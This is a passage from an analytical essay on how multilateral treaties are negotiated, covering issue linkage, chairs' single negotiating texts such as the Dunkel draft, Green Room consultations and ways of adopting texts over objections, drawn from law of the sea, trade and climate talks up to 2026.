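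The developing countries' main gain depended on mining and was worth little for a long time. According to Clingan, mining was never an immediate prospect during the talks, and by 1986 he described it as moribund. C's 3 points in the example are certain, but the matching gain at the conference was only a forecast, and landlocked countries had given up open fishing grounds in exchange for it.

Clingan gives a mixed answer on whether it was wise to include mining. Including it gave governments that wanted to redistribute resources a committee of their own, so the committee on coastal waters could work with less rhetoric. But the conference ended in discord over mining, when the United States refused to accept that part of the text. He concludes that including it was probably inevitable and even desirable, because the talks would have failed early if the industrial states had refused to discuss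 it. Beesley's account supports him. The seabed was almost the only subject on which the Group of 77 could take a common position, so a conference without it would have had little to offer them as a bloc.

### The Uruguay Round bargain

In the Uruguay Round, developing countries and farm exporters wanted to sell more crops, textiles and clothing in rich countries. The United States, Europe and Japan wanted rules on intellectual property and on services such as banking and telecommunications. The division was only partly between rich and poor countries, because the United States also exported farm goods and was among those demanding that Europe and Japan open their markets.

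On agriculture, governments agreed to turn import quotas into tariffs, reduce those tariffs and cut subsidies. Japan ended its ban on rice imports and agreed to import 7 percent of the rice it consumed. The European Union gave up a levy that had varied to keep cheap imports out, and agreed to cut domestic farm subsidies by 20 percent, far short of the abolition the Americans had demanded at the start. On textiles, importing countries agreed to phase out over ten years their long-standing quotas on clothing and fabric from developing countries.

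In exchange, every WTO member had to protect patents for at least 20 years, including patents on medicines, which many developing countries had not granted. Members also accepted limits on the conditions they could attach to foreign investment, and rules on services that let each member list the sectors it was willing to open. Developing countries had extra years to comply. Wolfe doubts that they wanted the rules on patents and investment for their own sake.

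Several governments made it clear that they would not settle some parts without the others. The United States put its own protected farm products on the table this time. When Europe, Japan and the United States could not offer a substantial farm package at the Brussels meeting in December 1990, Latin American countries walked out and refused to negotiate on anything else. Davis argues that such behaviour is what makes a linkage credible, because governments can put many issues on one agenda without anyone believing that failure on one will block agreement on the others.

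Putting the agreements into one organisation also made them easier to enforce. If a member breaks the patent rules and refuses to change course, the injured member may in some cases be allowed to raise tariffs on the offender's goods. Suppose it takes a threat of 3 points to prevent cheating on tariffs and 5 to prevent cheating on patents, while members can threaten 6 points over tariffs but only 3 over patents. The patent agreement would fail on its own, but if the two are linked, members can threaten 9 points in total and need only 8.

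*Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, a theoretical paper, identifies a limit to this argument. Linking issues helps when they are independent, and helps more when they are substitutes, because losing both then hurts more than the sum of losing each alone. When issues are complements, losing one already makes the other less valuable, so the threat of losing both is weaker and separate agreements may work better.

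### Did linkage open farm markets?

Davis tested the effect of linkage on 267 cases from 1970 to 1999 in which the United States negotiated with Japan or Europe over a farm product. She sorted the outcomes into no opening, minor opening and major opening. She scored each negotiation from 0 to 3 for how firmly it tied farm products to industry or services. Talks on farm products alone scored 0, loosely linked talks such as those among Pacific countries scored 1, the Tokyo Round scored 2 and the Uruguay Round scored 3. Her statistical model also controlled for American threats, government budgets, economic growth and other influences.

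For Japan, moving from no linkage between issues to the strongest kind raised the likelihood of a major opening of farm markets by 70 percent on average, other things being equal. The published version of the study, Davis (2004), *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, reports that linkage encouraged farm liberalisation in both Japan and Europe. Davis attributes this to domestic lobbying. Farmers lobby hard against imports, while the consumers who would benefit rarely organise. In a package, industrial exporters cannot get what they want unless the farm deal goes through, so they lobby for it.

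The losers still needed compensation. The Japanese government passed a 6-billion-dollar programme for rural areas when it ratified the farm agreement, and large payments to farmers under Europe's reforms raised its farm budget. This spending also suggests that the governments were not simply trying to save money.

Davis gave every Uruguay Round case the highest score for linkage, so if something else about that round made governments more willing to open their markets, its effect could show up in the model as an effect of linkage. Governments that were already inclined to reform may also have been readier to join a tightly linked round. Linkage was also not the only thing that worked. A GATT ruling that a policy broke the rules was the most important factor in Japan, though such rulings had no significant effect on Europe. Still, a contrast within one product suggests that linkage helped.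 In the Uruguay Round, Europe agreed to cut its export subsidies for beef by 38 percent, while in separate talks during the same years it refused to lift its ban on American beef treated with hormones. The comparison is imperfect because the two demands were different and the ban involved public fears about food safety.

### Were poor countries short-changed?

Many developing countries came to think they had given up too much. Patel (2003), in *Single Undertaking*, written for the South Centre, argues that the meaning of "single undertaking" changed during the Uruguay Round. In 1986 ministers agreed to treat the negotiations as one undertaking. By the end, the draft final act obliged every member to accept every result, an interpretation that Patel thinks never had real consensus. He also quotes the head of UNCTAD, the UN body for trade and development, who warned developing countries in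 1999 that an outcome in which "one side has 90 per cent and the other side 10 per cent" could happen again.

The economist Michael Finger, who developed the case with Julio Nogués, was a leading critic of the outcome. Wolfe cites him on developing countries' fear of again having to accept rules that they barely understood and could not afford to carry out. The two sides of the bargain differed in kind. A government can cut a tariff at little administrative cost, and its own consumers benefit from cheaper imports. Running a patent system takes trained staff and money, and where foreigners own most of the patents, the extra money that consumers pay goes abroad. The timing was also uneven, because importing countries could keep quotas on about half of the textile trade until the last day of the ten-year phase-out.

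Defenders reply that poor countries do better in a package than outside one. Julio Lacarte Muro of Uruguay, who chaired one of the negotiating groups, argued that talks on several subjects at once let developing countries offset concessions in one area with gains in another. The economist Jagdish Bhagwati regarded the common set of rules as a considerable achievement. Wolfe adds that the single undertaking lets small members make the most of their veto, because the others cannot easily go on without them. Developing countries were not equal partners under the Tokyo Round approach either. It excused them from new obligations but left them on the edge of the system.

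Much of the disagreement depends on what the package is compared with. The WTO agreement could only be accepted as a whole, so a country that refused the patent rules could not return to its 1986 position and would have stayed outside an organisation that included its main export markets. A government's signature therefore shows that it preferred the package to being left out, as C did under A's threat, but not that it preferred the package to the old system. Defenders have a stronger case when they say the package was better than exclusion than when they treat acceptance as proof of a fair exchange.

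Wolfe reports that disputes over implementing the Uruguay agreements slowed the launch of another round in the late 1990s, and that developing countries began to negotiate exemptions before accepting any new rule. But they also used the package to put aid for building up their trade on the agenda alongside new obligations. Patel cites the economist Gerald Helleiner, who wanted to abandon the single undertaking and let countries opt out of particular agreements. That would have spared poor countries the patent rules, but Europe and Japan could also have opted out of the farm agreement.

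### Climate: emission cuts for money

Climate packages mostly trade emission cuts for finance. Rich countries want large developing countries to limit their emissions and report on them openly, while developing countries want money for cleaner energy and for coping with climate damage. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, rich countries set a goal of raising 100 billion dollars a year by 2020, and tied it to meaningful action and openness by developing countries. They reached that sum in 2022, two years late.

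This exchange is weaker than the one in trade. A WTO member that loses a promised tariff cut can ask for permission to retaliate, but a developing country that does not receive the money it was promised has no comparable remedy, and neither does a donor whose partner misses a target. The issues under negotiation also keep changing. According to *To Link or Not to Link?* (2014), a study that draws on the climate talks, states add and remove issues to shift the outcome in their favour.

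The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement kept finance in the package but stopped bargaining over each country's emission cuts. Every government sets its own target, so none has to offer concessions to secure a particular cut from another. In *Making the Paris Process More Effective*, Sabel and Victor welcome this change after years of failed attempts at integrated agreements acceptable to all nations. They regard splitting the climate problem into smaller units as a crucial first step towards cooperation. The drawback is that a country that sets itself an easy target gives up nothing, and the others have no concession to withhold in return.

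## Putting one text on the table, and who writes it

Governments that have settled which issues belong in a package still have to agree on its wording. The sea conference had no draft treaty to start from, so it worked out a way of turning a great number of rival proposals into one document, as the United Nations retrospective recounts. Chairs in trade and climate talks have since used parts of the same method:

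1. States submit proposals, and a committee reduces them to a few alternatives on each issue.
2. States ask a chair to write one draft, with a single version of each article.
3. Delegations criticise the draft, all together or in smaller groups that take the hardest points.
4. The chair issues a revised version, and the cycle repeats. (Negotiators on autonomous weapons in Geneva call theirs a "rolling text".)
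5. After a while, the chair changes a provision only if the change has wide support.

The fifth step puts the burden on whoever wants a change. Suppose 150 states are arguing about how far from shore a coastal state may control fishing. Sixty want 200 miles, 50 want 100 and 40 want 12. The chair will alter the draft only if 100 states support the change. If the chair's draft has 200 miles, a proposal to cut it to 100 gets 90 supporters and fails. If the draft has 100 miles, only 60 states want more and only 40 want less, so 100 stands. The chair's first draft therefore determines whether the limit is 200 miles or 100.

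The chair's freedom has limits, though. If the draft says 12 miles but 110 states prefer 100, the number changes. Buzan similarly argues, about the sea conference, that a single text must reflect the main trends of opinion to be useful. It commits nobody, but it draws states away from their separate starting points.

### From rival proposals to one draft

In Caracas in 1974, the conference's second committee, which covered most of the existing law of the sea, produced only a paper on "main trends" that set out the leading alternatives. The committee's chair, Andrés Aguilar of Venezuela, had also written a single text, but other delegates persuaded him that it was the wrong time for it, as Miles (1977) recounts in *The structure and effects of the decision process in the Seabed Committee*.

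The next session, in Geneva in 1975, spent six weeks in deadlock, according to Lake's *Report on the Third Session of the U.N. Conference*. The United Nations' *Third Session Provisional Summary Record of the Fifty-Fourth Plenary Meeting* (1975) records the argument of the conference's president, H. S. Amerasinghe, that small groups were talking to one another, but a negotiation among all the states needed one text to which any delegation could propose amendments. A working group on seabed mining was already trying this. Its chair had circulated an unsigned paper on mining contracts, which no delegation had to defend as its own, and told members that it was not a compromise and that they could renegotiate all of it.

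The three committee chairs produced their texts at the end of the session, and Amerasinghe later added a fourth on settling disputes. The chairs had no instructions about substance, so they could choose among the proposals or write something new. Lake reports that delegations doubted whether the chairs were the right people to write a draft. Yet the second committee's text, prepared by Reynaldo Galindo Pohl of El Salvador, was reportedly not very different from the one Aguilar had withheld in Caracas. A year of deadlock seems to have affected delegates' willingness to receive a chair's draft more than the content of the draft.

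Aguilar returned to the chair in 1976, went through the text with the committee article by article, and issued a revised version. In *Report by Mr. Andres Aguilar M., Chairman of the Second Committee*, Aguilar (1976) counts 58 informal meetings of the committee and its negotiating groups during that summer's session. He refused to offer compromise wording in the groups because another paper from the chair could have confused delegations about the status of the revised text, and because he thought it was now their turn to propose compromises.

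In June 1977 the conference asked Amerasinghe and the chairs to merge everything into one "composite" text. Amerasinghe explained in the United Nations' *Memorandum by the President of the Conference on document A/CONF.62/WP.10* (1977) that the result was only a "procedural device". In 1958 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, had supplied the draft, and its articles stood unless the required majority rejected them. The 1977 text had no such protection, and any delegation could still suggest revisions. But delegations found the chairs' texts hard to change, and the UN retrospective calls the chairs' power "enormous".

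The merger also showed the danger of that power. Each chair had the last word on the articles from their own committee. Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the seabed committee, used it to strengthen the provisions on transferring mining technology to the international authority. Amerasinghe stressed that he and the chairs did not share responsibility for the result. The British government told its parliament that the composite text improved on the 1976 version, especially in its rules on foreign ships (UK Parliament, *Law of the Sea Conference*, 1977). But the chief American negotiator, Elliot Richardson, publicly condemned both Engo's articles and how he had produced them.

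### Changes only with wide support

The conference tightened the procedure in April 1978. The decision, recorded in the United Nations' *Reports of the Committees and Negotiating Groups* (1978), barred the president and the chairs from changing the composite text on their own initiative. A change had to come out of the negotiations or be presented to the full conference and find "widespread and substantial support" there that improved the prospect of consensus. An earlier draft of the decision had required an "overwhelming majority". The final wording gave no number, so the president and the chairs had to judge whether support was sufficient. They also had to revise the text as a team.

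The conference also set up seven negotiating groups for what it called the hard-core issues. Three dealt with who could mine the seabed, what they would pay, and how the international authority would govern itself. The others covered fishing rights for landlocked states, disputes over coastal states' rights in their economic zones, the outer edge of the continental shelf, and boundaries between neighbours. Each group had a nucleus of the countries most concerned, but any other state could join with equal status. The coastal and landlocked states couldn't even agree on what to call the fishing group's issue, so the conference printed both names.

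Tommy Koh, who later became the conference's president, chaired the group on mining payments. The composite text had no figures for these because Engo thought it too early to include any, and states disagreed over whether miners should pay a charge on production or a share of profits. By September 1978 Koh's group had proposed figures, as Oxman (1979) describes in *The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea*. A company would pay 500,000 dollars to apply and 1 million dollars a year from the start of its contract. It could then choose between a production charge alone and a lower production charge plus a share of its proceeds. The single text let a few delegations work on this gap while the rest of the package stayed unchanged.

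The team issued revised versions in 1979 and 1980, and the last became the draft convention. Delegations were still submitting formal amendments in 1982, but by then most of them were asking for changes to a document the conference had been working on for seven years.

### Did coastal states capture the draft?

Miles thought in 1977 that the conference would probably fail. He called its decision system cumbersome and inefficient, and thought that negotiating the whole law of the sea at once was a major error. He also argued that coastal states had captured the Group of 77, so the revised text failed landlocked states, states that fished far from home, and the advanced maritime states that wanted freedom to do research at sea. He expected several of these states to stay out of any convention, and he expected no universal solution.

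He was wrong about failure, since the conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions, and most of the world's states later joined. The United States stayed out because of seabed mining, not the coastal zones or marine research.

His charge of capture holds up much better. The 200-mile zones survived every revision and the landlocked states' gains stayed small, partly because governments did not wait for a treaty. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(1977)139* (1977) reported that most countries extending their fishing limits were already justifying the step by the "law emerging" in the second committee, and that most new bilateral fishing agreements rested on it too. The draft was therefore shaping practice at sea five years before it was adopted. Each new national zone made the landlocked states' objections harder to satisfy, but it also made the wide agreement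 that Miles thought unlikely easier to reach.

Although the coastal states captured the text, the chair's own country did not control it. Venezuela, whose ambassador had written the 1976 revision, was one of the four states that voted against the convention.

### The Dunkel draft

Negotiators in the Uruguay Round of trade talks tried a bracketed draft in 1990 and a clean one in 1991. The 1990 draft went to ministers in Brussels that December. Raghavan (1990), in *TNC Forwards to Ministers Square-Bracket-Studded Text*, describes 391 pages full of square brackets, with commentaries on the decisions ministers had to take. Even the title, "Final Act", was in brackets. Delegates received the draft minutes before the meeting that forwarded it. Ministers had a few days to resolve the disagreements marked in the text, and they failed.

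Arthur Dunkel, the head of GATT, changed the method the following autumn. In September 1991 he told delegates that he would offer his own proposal if they could not agree by November. One negotiator told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that governments would have to take it or leave it. Raghavan (1991) reported in *And Now GATT's "Window of Opportunity" in November!* that GATT officials were saying privately that Dunkel and the chairs of the negotiating groups would write clean texts themselves if the negotiators did not. This gave negotiators a reason to settle what they could, since they would lose control of whatever they left open.

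On 20 December Dunkel presented a 441-page draft, complete except for the lists of each country's tariff cuts and service commitments. Raghavan (1992) reports in *The Optimists and Pessimists on the Uruguay Round* that delegates received it at midnight, and that Dunkel called it a "single package", adjourned the meeting straight after his speech and gave them until 13 January to respond. Governments had negotiated most of the text, but SUNS (1992), a Geneva news bulletin sympathetic to developing countries, reported that Dunkel had filled the gaps in a few key areas himself, by what he called "conciliation and arbitration".

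Dunkel did not present the draft as final, but delegates understood that reopening one part could undo the whole package. Australia publicly accepted the draft. Many diplomats from developing countries told Raghavan privately that the package had little in it for them, but that reopening it might leave them worse off. Raghavan also objected that the draft created a new trade organisation and a single system for settling disputes, although ministers had reserved such decisions for themselves.

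The strongest members could still get changes. The European Community rejected the farm section because it wanted to exempt its planned payments to farmers from the cuts. In November 1992 it agreed with the United States to exempt much of this money and to reduce the required cut in the volume of subsidised exports from 24 to 21 percent. The United States had helped negotiate the text on the new organisation, but in December 1992 it opposed it and proposed a looser arrangement (SUNS 1993). It eventually accepted the organisation under a different name, the WTO.

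The burden of changing Dunkel's text fell less heavily on Europe and America, which could reopen a section because the round could not close without them. Most of the rest of the text survived two more years of bargaining. In a 1993 tribute that the WTO has published, a speaker suggested that presenting the draft might prove to be the round's defining moment.

### A leaked draft and an open one

The Danish hosts of the 2009 climate conference in Copenhagen prepared their own text. States' official draft had grown to about 200 pages earlier that year, and Denmark wanted something that heads of government could sign. It showed the text to a few governments before the conference, and the *Guardian* published it on the second day. The draft would have set limits for developing countries and, by the *Guardian*'s reading, let people in rich countries emit almost twice as much in 2050 as people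 in poor ones. The Group of 77 denounced it. Denmark called it an informal paper and never tabled it. In the second week, Denmark's prime minister proposed to introduce a new text, but China, India, Brazil and others objected. A much smaller group of leaders then wrote the Copenhagen Accord.

Dunkel's draft was just as much one man's choice of compromises, but he had warned delegates for three months that it was coming, built it mostly from texts they had negotiated, and given it to all of them at once. Most governments got the Danish draft from a newspaper and had no way of knowing what else the hosts had shown to others.

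The text that led to the Paris Agreement began in Geneva in February 2015 as 86 pages of states' own proposals. That June the two co-chairs of the talks promised a shorter version but said the Geneva text would remain the only official one until Paris, according to TWN (2015), the news service of the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. In October they issued a draft of 20 pages. Developing countries complained that it left out their main proposals, and within days delegations had put enough back to take it past 50 pages. The full negotiating group had not discussed all of the accompanying decision, so the Group of 77 and China insisted on a footnote that said so, TWN reported.

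France took over the drafting in Paris by stages. On 5 December the parties created the Paris Committee, a single body open to all of them, under the French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius. Ministers began consultations on the disputed points the next day. As Ajit reports in *Call for Party-driven, text-based negotiations for Paris agreement*, many developing countries used the committee's first meeting to demand that states negotiate on the text itself, in the open. On 9 December Fabius released a version that he said cut the text from 43 pages to 29 and removed three quarters of the bracketed points. The next evening's version had 27 pages and a few dozen brackets, and the final one, on 12 December, had 31 pages and no brackets.

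France therefore wrote the final compromises, as Denmark had tried to, but each version followed from one that every government had seen. Paris also asked less of each state, since countries set their own emission targets, and six more years of talks had settled much of what Copenhagen left open.

### When to table a draft, and in what form

The table compares the drafts on three choices: timing, form and authorship.

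| Draft | Timing | Form | Who wrote it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea, 1975 | After two sessions of debate | One version of each article | Chairs, at states' request | Basis of the convention |
| Trade, 1990 | Days before the deadline | 391 pages, heavily bracketed | Negotiating groups | Ministers failed to agree |
| Trade, 1991 | A year after a missed deadline | 441 pages, almost clean | Dunkel, mostly from negotiated texts | Basis of the 1994 deal |
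| Copenhagen, 2009 | Before the conference opened | Short draft agreement | Hosts, with a few governments | Leaked and never tabled |
| Paris, 2015 | In stages up to the last day | Brackets reduced to none | States, then the hosts | Adopted |

An early draft gives governments time to study it and send instructions. But a chair who writes one before states have explained their positions has to guess where they will compromise, and they may dismiss the draft, as Aguilar's colleagues feared in Caracas. A late draft benefits from the pressure of the deadline but leaves small delegations no time to find out what is in it, a problem that recurred when texts were released late in Antalya in 2026.

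Brackets record disagreement accurately, but bracketed drafts tend to grow because states give nothing up by adding brackets. With a clean draft, a state that dislikes a provision must object openly and explain what it would put in its place. However, a government may find so little of its own position in a clean draft that it rejects the whole document. Chairs can reduce this risk by keeping the states' own text as the official one while delegations try out a shorter version, as the co-chairs did in 2015. This protects delegations' trust but slows the talks.

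States back a text they write themselves, but it is rarely coherent. A chair's text is coherent, but delegations' acceptance of it depends on whether they asked for it and trust the chair. The sea conference asked its chairs for a text, and Dunkel wrote his after an expired deadline and a public warning. Denmark wrote its text without a request, an expired deadline or a public warning.

### Small groups and the states outside them

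A hundred and fifty delegations cannot draft a text together, so at some point a few of them draft it separately. At the sea conference, the best known of these smaller groups was the Evensen Group, named after the Norwegian who ran it, Jens Evensen. Lake called it "somewhat elitist but representative". Its members were heads of delegation who worked out compromises among themselves and hoped the others would accept them.

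Aguilar explained that when he chose the members of smaller groups in 1976, he balanced the opposing interests, kept a geographical spread, and added some delegations whose positions suited them to finding a compromise. Even then, a group could not commit delegations outside it. One of his groups went through the articles on landlocked states' access to the sea line by line, and its chairman reported what he thought most members could accept. When he presented the results to the committee, several delegations expressed reservations, and Aguilar wrote that he could not conceal his disappointment.

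The WTO's version is the Green Room, named after a conference room at its Geneva headquarters. The director-general or a conference chair invites some 20 to 40 delegations, always including the largest traders, to settle a point before it goes to the full membership. In Raghavan's account of the 1990 draft, delegates who had been in the room could at least check the commentaries against what had been said there, but the others had never seen the commentaries. Even major developing countries lacked the staff to attend every meeting.

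At the 1999 ministerial conference in Seattle, the American chair held Green Room meetings that excluded many members. African trade ministers declared that they could not join a consensus under those conditions, and Latin American and Caribbean governments issued a similar warning. The conference collapsed. These objections were not the only cause, since the United States and Europe were also far apart on farm trade. But no chair could have declared a consensus while dozens of members were saying in advance that they would object.

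Two years later the same kind of complaint achieved nothing. *Power Politics in the WTO* (2003), by Focus on the Global South, a campaign group hostile to the WTO, quotes a delegate on the draft for the Doha ministerial conference. The draft came out on a Saturday, and 20 developing countries had sent a letter asking for changes by Monday. The chair of the WTO's General Council, Stuart Harbinson of Hong Kong, "simply said no". The delegate insisted that his colleagues had taken part fully and that the chair had ignored them. Ministers still launched the round in Doha.

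The delegate's complaint suggests that a seat in the room is not enough. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2003), a study of bargaining in GATT and the WTO, argues that the power of strong states invisibly weights the bargaining in their favour. It finds that members mostly follow the rules when they start trade rounds, but that strong states use their power to close them, when the binding law is made. The outcomes can then be lopsided and may even leave some states worse off. On this view, a more open Green Room would change the atmosphere more than the result. Seattle is evidence against the strongest form of that claim, because excluded states that act together can stop a conference, though they have found it much harder to get their own wording into a text.

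### Does good management change the outcome?

*How Effective Negotiation Management Promotes Multilateral Cooperation*, a 2014 book by the political scientist Kai Monheim, tries to measure how much it matters how a conference is run. It compares three pairs of meetings, each made up of a failure and a later success on the same subject. The pairs are Copenhagen in 2009 and Cancún in 2010 on climate, Seattle and Doha on trade, and the talks on trade in genetically modified organisms, which collapsed in 1999 and produced a treaty in 2000. Monheim interviewed 62 organisers and negotiators, and looked at how open and capable the organisers were, how much authority the lead organiser had, and whether delegates reasoned with one another or only traded demands.

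He concluded that good management raises the chances of agreement, though states' interests also matter. Mexico's handling of Cancún is the clearest case. Its foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, kept assuring delegates that there was no secret text, and she opened consultations to any party that wanted to attend. Many of the governments that had fought over the Danish draft a year earlier adopted a set of agreements at Cancún.

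Pairing the meetings makes sense because a state's basic interests change little in a year or two. But in all three pairs, the successful meeting came second. Delegates at the later meeting had a more mature draft, lower expectations and the memory of a public failure, and any of these could have helped them reach agreement without better management. Interviewees also knew how each meeting had ended, which may have affected how they remembered the organisers. Six meetings are too few to separate these influences.

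Doha complicates the case for openness. It counts as a success, yet the General Council's chair had rejected 20 governments' amendments to the draft. The attacks of 11 September 2001, two months before the meeting, had also given ministers a new reason to show unity. Openness probably helped at Cancún, where the previous failure had been partly about secrecy. Ministers at Doha reached agreement without much openness, but the round they launched there never closed.

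## Closing the deal when someone objects

A conference spends its last hours in plenary, the meeting open to every delegation, where the chair puts the finished text to the room. If someone objects, the chair can do one of five things:

- call a vote, if the rules allow one
- overrule the objector and declare the text adopted
- ask the conference to "take note" of the text, which acknowledges it without approving it
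- put the contents into a statement on the chair's own authority
- drop the text and save the decisions that do not depend on it

### Voting on the sea convention

Of the three sets of talks, only those on the law of the sea have closed with a vote. On 30 April 1982 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the convention, which ruled out adoption by consensus. The convention passed by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. Abstentions do not count as votes cast, so it needed 90 of 134 votes for a two-thirds majority. It would have passed even if all 17 abstaining states had voted against it.

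The four opponents objected for largely different reasons. The United States rejected the mining rules. Turkey and Venezuela, which had maritime boundary disputes with Greece and Colombia respectively, wanted the right to make reservations. Israel objected to the status the conference gave the Palestine Liberation Organization. None of the four has joined the convention.

The abstentions did as much damage at first. Nine came from the Soviet bloc, which thought a resolution on early investors in mining favoured American companies. Seven came from Western Europe, including Britain, West Germany and Italy, and one from Thailand. Many of the companies able to mine the deep seabed were based in these countries or in the United States. When the sixtieth state ratified in November 1993, nearly all the ratifications had come from developing countries, so the new seabed authority was about to open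 without most of the governments expected to pay for it. Most industrial states joined only after a further agreement changed the mining rules.

In return, the other states got a finished text that no single government could keep under negotiation, and coastal states could cite it when they claimed their zones. If they had kept seeking consensus, they would have been bargaining with an American government that disliked the principles of the mining section as well as its details.

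### Taking note at Copenhagen

The Copenhagen climate conference of 2009 had no voting rule to use if consensus failed. On the evening of 18 December the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the last points of the Copenhagen Accord, and President Obama announced it before most delegations had read it. The closing plenary began at about three the next morning, and the Danish prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, gave delegations an hour to consider the text.

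Tuvalu, Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua and Sudan refused to adopt the Copenhagen Accord. Tuvalu argued that the Accord's limit of 2 degrees of warming would not save low-lying islands. The four Latin American countries objected that a small group had written the text for everyone else. Many other developing countries, including some island states, pleaded for adoption because the Accord promised them money. The argument went on through the night. By morning a vice-president of the conference had replaced Rasmussen in the chair and gavelled through a one-line decision that the conference "takes note" of the Accord.

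The UN General Assembly stated in 2001 that "takes note" means neither approval nor disapproval. The Copenhagen Accord, which the climate parties only took note of, therefore had no standing as their decision, and the UN climate secretariat could not treat it as an instruction. Governments that supported the Accord had to write in to say so, and more than 140 eventually did.

A year later, the Cancún conference put the main contents of the Accord into formal decisions: the 2-degree goal, the promise of 100 billion dollars a year and the lists of national pledges. Taking note had delayed the Accord's supporters, but they recovered because nearly all the large emitters still wanted the text, which would not be the case if a major power had refused it.

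### Overruling the objector

At the Cancún climate talks in December 2010, only Bolivia objected to the final decisions. Its ambassador, Pablo Solón, said that the pledges were far too weak and that Bolivia did not join the consensus. Patricia Espinosa, the Mexican foreign minister, replied that consensus did not give one delegation a veto, and declared the decisions adopted to long applause. Bolivia later called the adoption a betrayal of "the democratic principles" and "core values of the UN" (quoted in a policy brief by Better Climate Governance, 2021).

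Chairs had overruled objections before. A veteran observer recalls in The Financial Express' *No consensus on what consensus is* that when governments adopted the climate convention itself in 1992, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected, and the French chairman brought down the gavel anyway. The two countries had already seen how little an objection could count for when they led the fight against a voting rule.

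At the 2012 climate conference in Doha, the Qatari chair, Abdullah bin Hamad al-Attiyah, gavelled through a whole package of decisions in a few minutes while the Russian delegate tried to get the floor. The package extended the Kyoto Protocol and restricted the use of surplus emission permits, which Russia, Ukraine and Belarus held in large amounts because their industries had shrunk after 1990. Al-Attiyah then said that the decisions reflected the will of the parties as a whole, and that the report of the meeting would record Russia's view.

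Russia retaliated the following June by demanding an agenda item on decision-making, and one of the standing committees lost a two-week session as a result. That was a serious loss, but a small one compared with saving the protocol's second period. The decision could go ahead without Russian cooperation because Russia had already refused to take a target for that period.

The Paris talks in 2015 ended less confrontationally. After a long delay over a verb that had threatened American participation, Laurent Fabius glanced round the hall, said that he heard no objection and brought down the gavel. Nicaragua's delegate, Paul Oquist, had wanted to speak before the decision but got the floor only afterwards, when he criticised the agreement as too weak to keep warming within safe limits. Nicaragua joined in October 2017.

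The UN climate conference in Baku in November 2024 set a new climate finance goal of 300 billion dollars a year by 2035. Developing countries had asked for 1.3 trillion. Azerbaijan's Mukhtar Babayev gavelled the decision through at once, and India's delegate, Chandni Raina, then told the hall that India had asked to speak before adoption and been ignored. She called the sum an "optical illusion", but the decision stood.

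India could also respond at later talks. In June 2025 a negotiating group that includes India, China and Saudi Arabia delayed the opening of the preparatory talks in Bonn by more than a day, demanding an agenda item on rich countries' duty to pay. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025), governments proposed eight extra agenda items before that year's conference in Belém, one of which again concerned that duty.

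### Which states can a chair overrule?

An objector's weakness explains less than one might expect about whether a chair overrules it. Bolivia was among the six states that blocked the adoption of the Copenhagen Accord, and a year later it objected alone and lost. Bolivia was no weaker by then, but the other five had stopped objecting, and Espinosa had spent the year removing the complaint about secret drafting that had united them. Chairs have also overruled Russia and India, which are both powerful.

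An objector's isolation matters more, and the procedure helps explain why. Under the draft rules applied in the climate talks, a delegation may appeal against a chair's ruling, which stands unless a simple majority rejects it. Decisions require consensus, but in principle a majority could settle a challenge to the chair's claim that consensus exists. Delegates know that a state with no allies would lose such an appeal.

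The chairs also overruled states whose cooperation was not needed to carry out the decision. Bolivia and Nicaragua emit very little, Russia had no new target under Kyoto, and India was to receive the Baku money, not pay it. If Babayev had gavelled through a sum that the European Union rejected, nobody would have paid it.

An objector's power matters mainly after it has been overruled. Any delegation can hold up an agenda, but a large one has the staff and allies to do it for two weeks and can tolerate other governments' irritation. These are only a handful of cases, and much depended on the chair's nerve, but they suggest that a chair can get a text adopted over one or two objectors whose participation the others don't need, and that the consequences come at the next meeting.

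### The chair's own statement

At the 2025 UN climate conference in Belém, scores of countries wanted a plan for moving away from fossil fuels and another for ending deforestation, but they could not get either into the formal decisions. Carbon Brief's *COP30* reports that the conference president, André Corrêa do Lago of Brazil, offered to draw up two "roadmaps" outside the UN process, and the supporters accepted. He did not need any country's consent because his roadmaps would not be binding.

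The Brazilian presidency's statement kept the idea of a fossil fuel roadmap alive for a year and moved the argument to Antalya, where the next presidency had to deal with it. But its opponents had conceded nothing. When the European Union and its allies tried to get the roadmap into the Antalya decision, opponents called it a voluntary initiative of the Brazilian presidency that had no place in a formal text. A chair can issue a statement without the parties' agreement, which also makes it easy for them to ignore.

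### Dropping the text at Antalya

Turkey and Australia shared the presidency of the 2026 conference. Turkey's environment minister, Murat Kurum, presided over the plenaries, and Australia's climate minister, Chris Bowen, ran the negotiations. They began work on a cover decision early, publishing "reflections" on 13 November, four days after the opening. Carbon Brief's *NEW* (2026) describes these as an organised summary of what countries wanted included. An editorial in the *Hindu*, quoted in Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026), criticised the early start because cover decisions usually come at the end, to sum up what delegates have already agreed.

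The drafting then continued in private. Chatterjee and Kung, who rely on unnamed negotiators, report that delegations saw no new texts between Thursday 19 November and the early hours of Sunday 22 November, and that several developing-country groups were not consulted in that time. Rumours spread that the presidency was talking only to rich countries.

On the Saturday evening, with the conference already a day late, the two camps visited the presidency in turn. The European Union, some small island states and some of the poorest countries said they would reject any outcome without the fossil fuel roadmap. Negotiators from the Arab Group and other developing-country groups then told the Australians to include nothing that lacked consensus, and some warned they could not accept a text containing voluntary initiatives. One suggested that the presidency issue its own declaration instead, and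 another asked it to abolish cover decisions.

The final draft, called the Antalya Pact, was an attempt at compromise between these demands. It reaffirmed the goal of limiting warming to 1.5 degrees and set a target for electricity to supply 35 percent of the world's final energy use by 2035. It also backed carbon capture on a scale of billions of tonnes (Das 2026, *COP31 ends with no major deal*). It referred to fossil fuels only indirectly, by recalling the 2023 Dubai agreement, which contains a commitment to move away from them.

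Poor countries did not get what they wanted either. The draft promised to triple money for adapting to climate change by 2035, but it gave no baseline or sum, and the presidency had dropped a proposal for at least 120 billion dollars a year. The COP Observatory's *Who gets to explain a failure?* (2026), an eyewitness account by Jen Iris Allan, notes that the African Group was willing to support the text despite objecting to parts of it.

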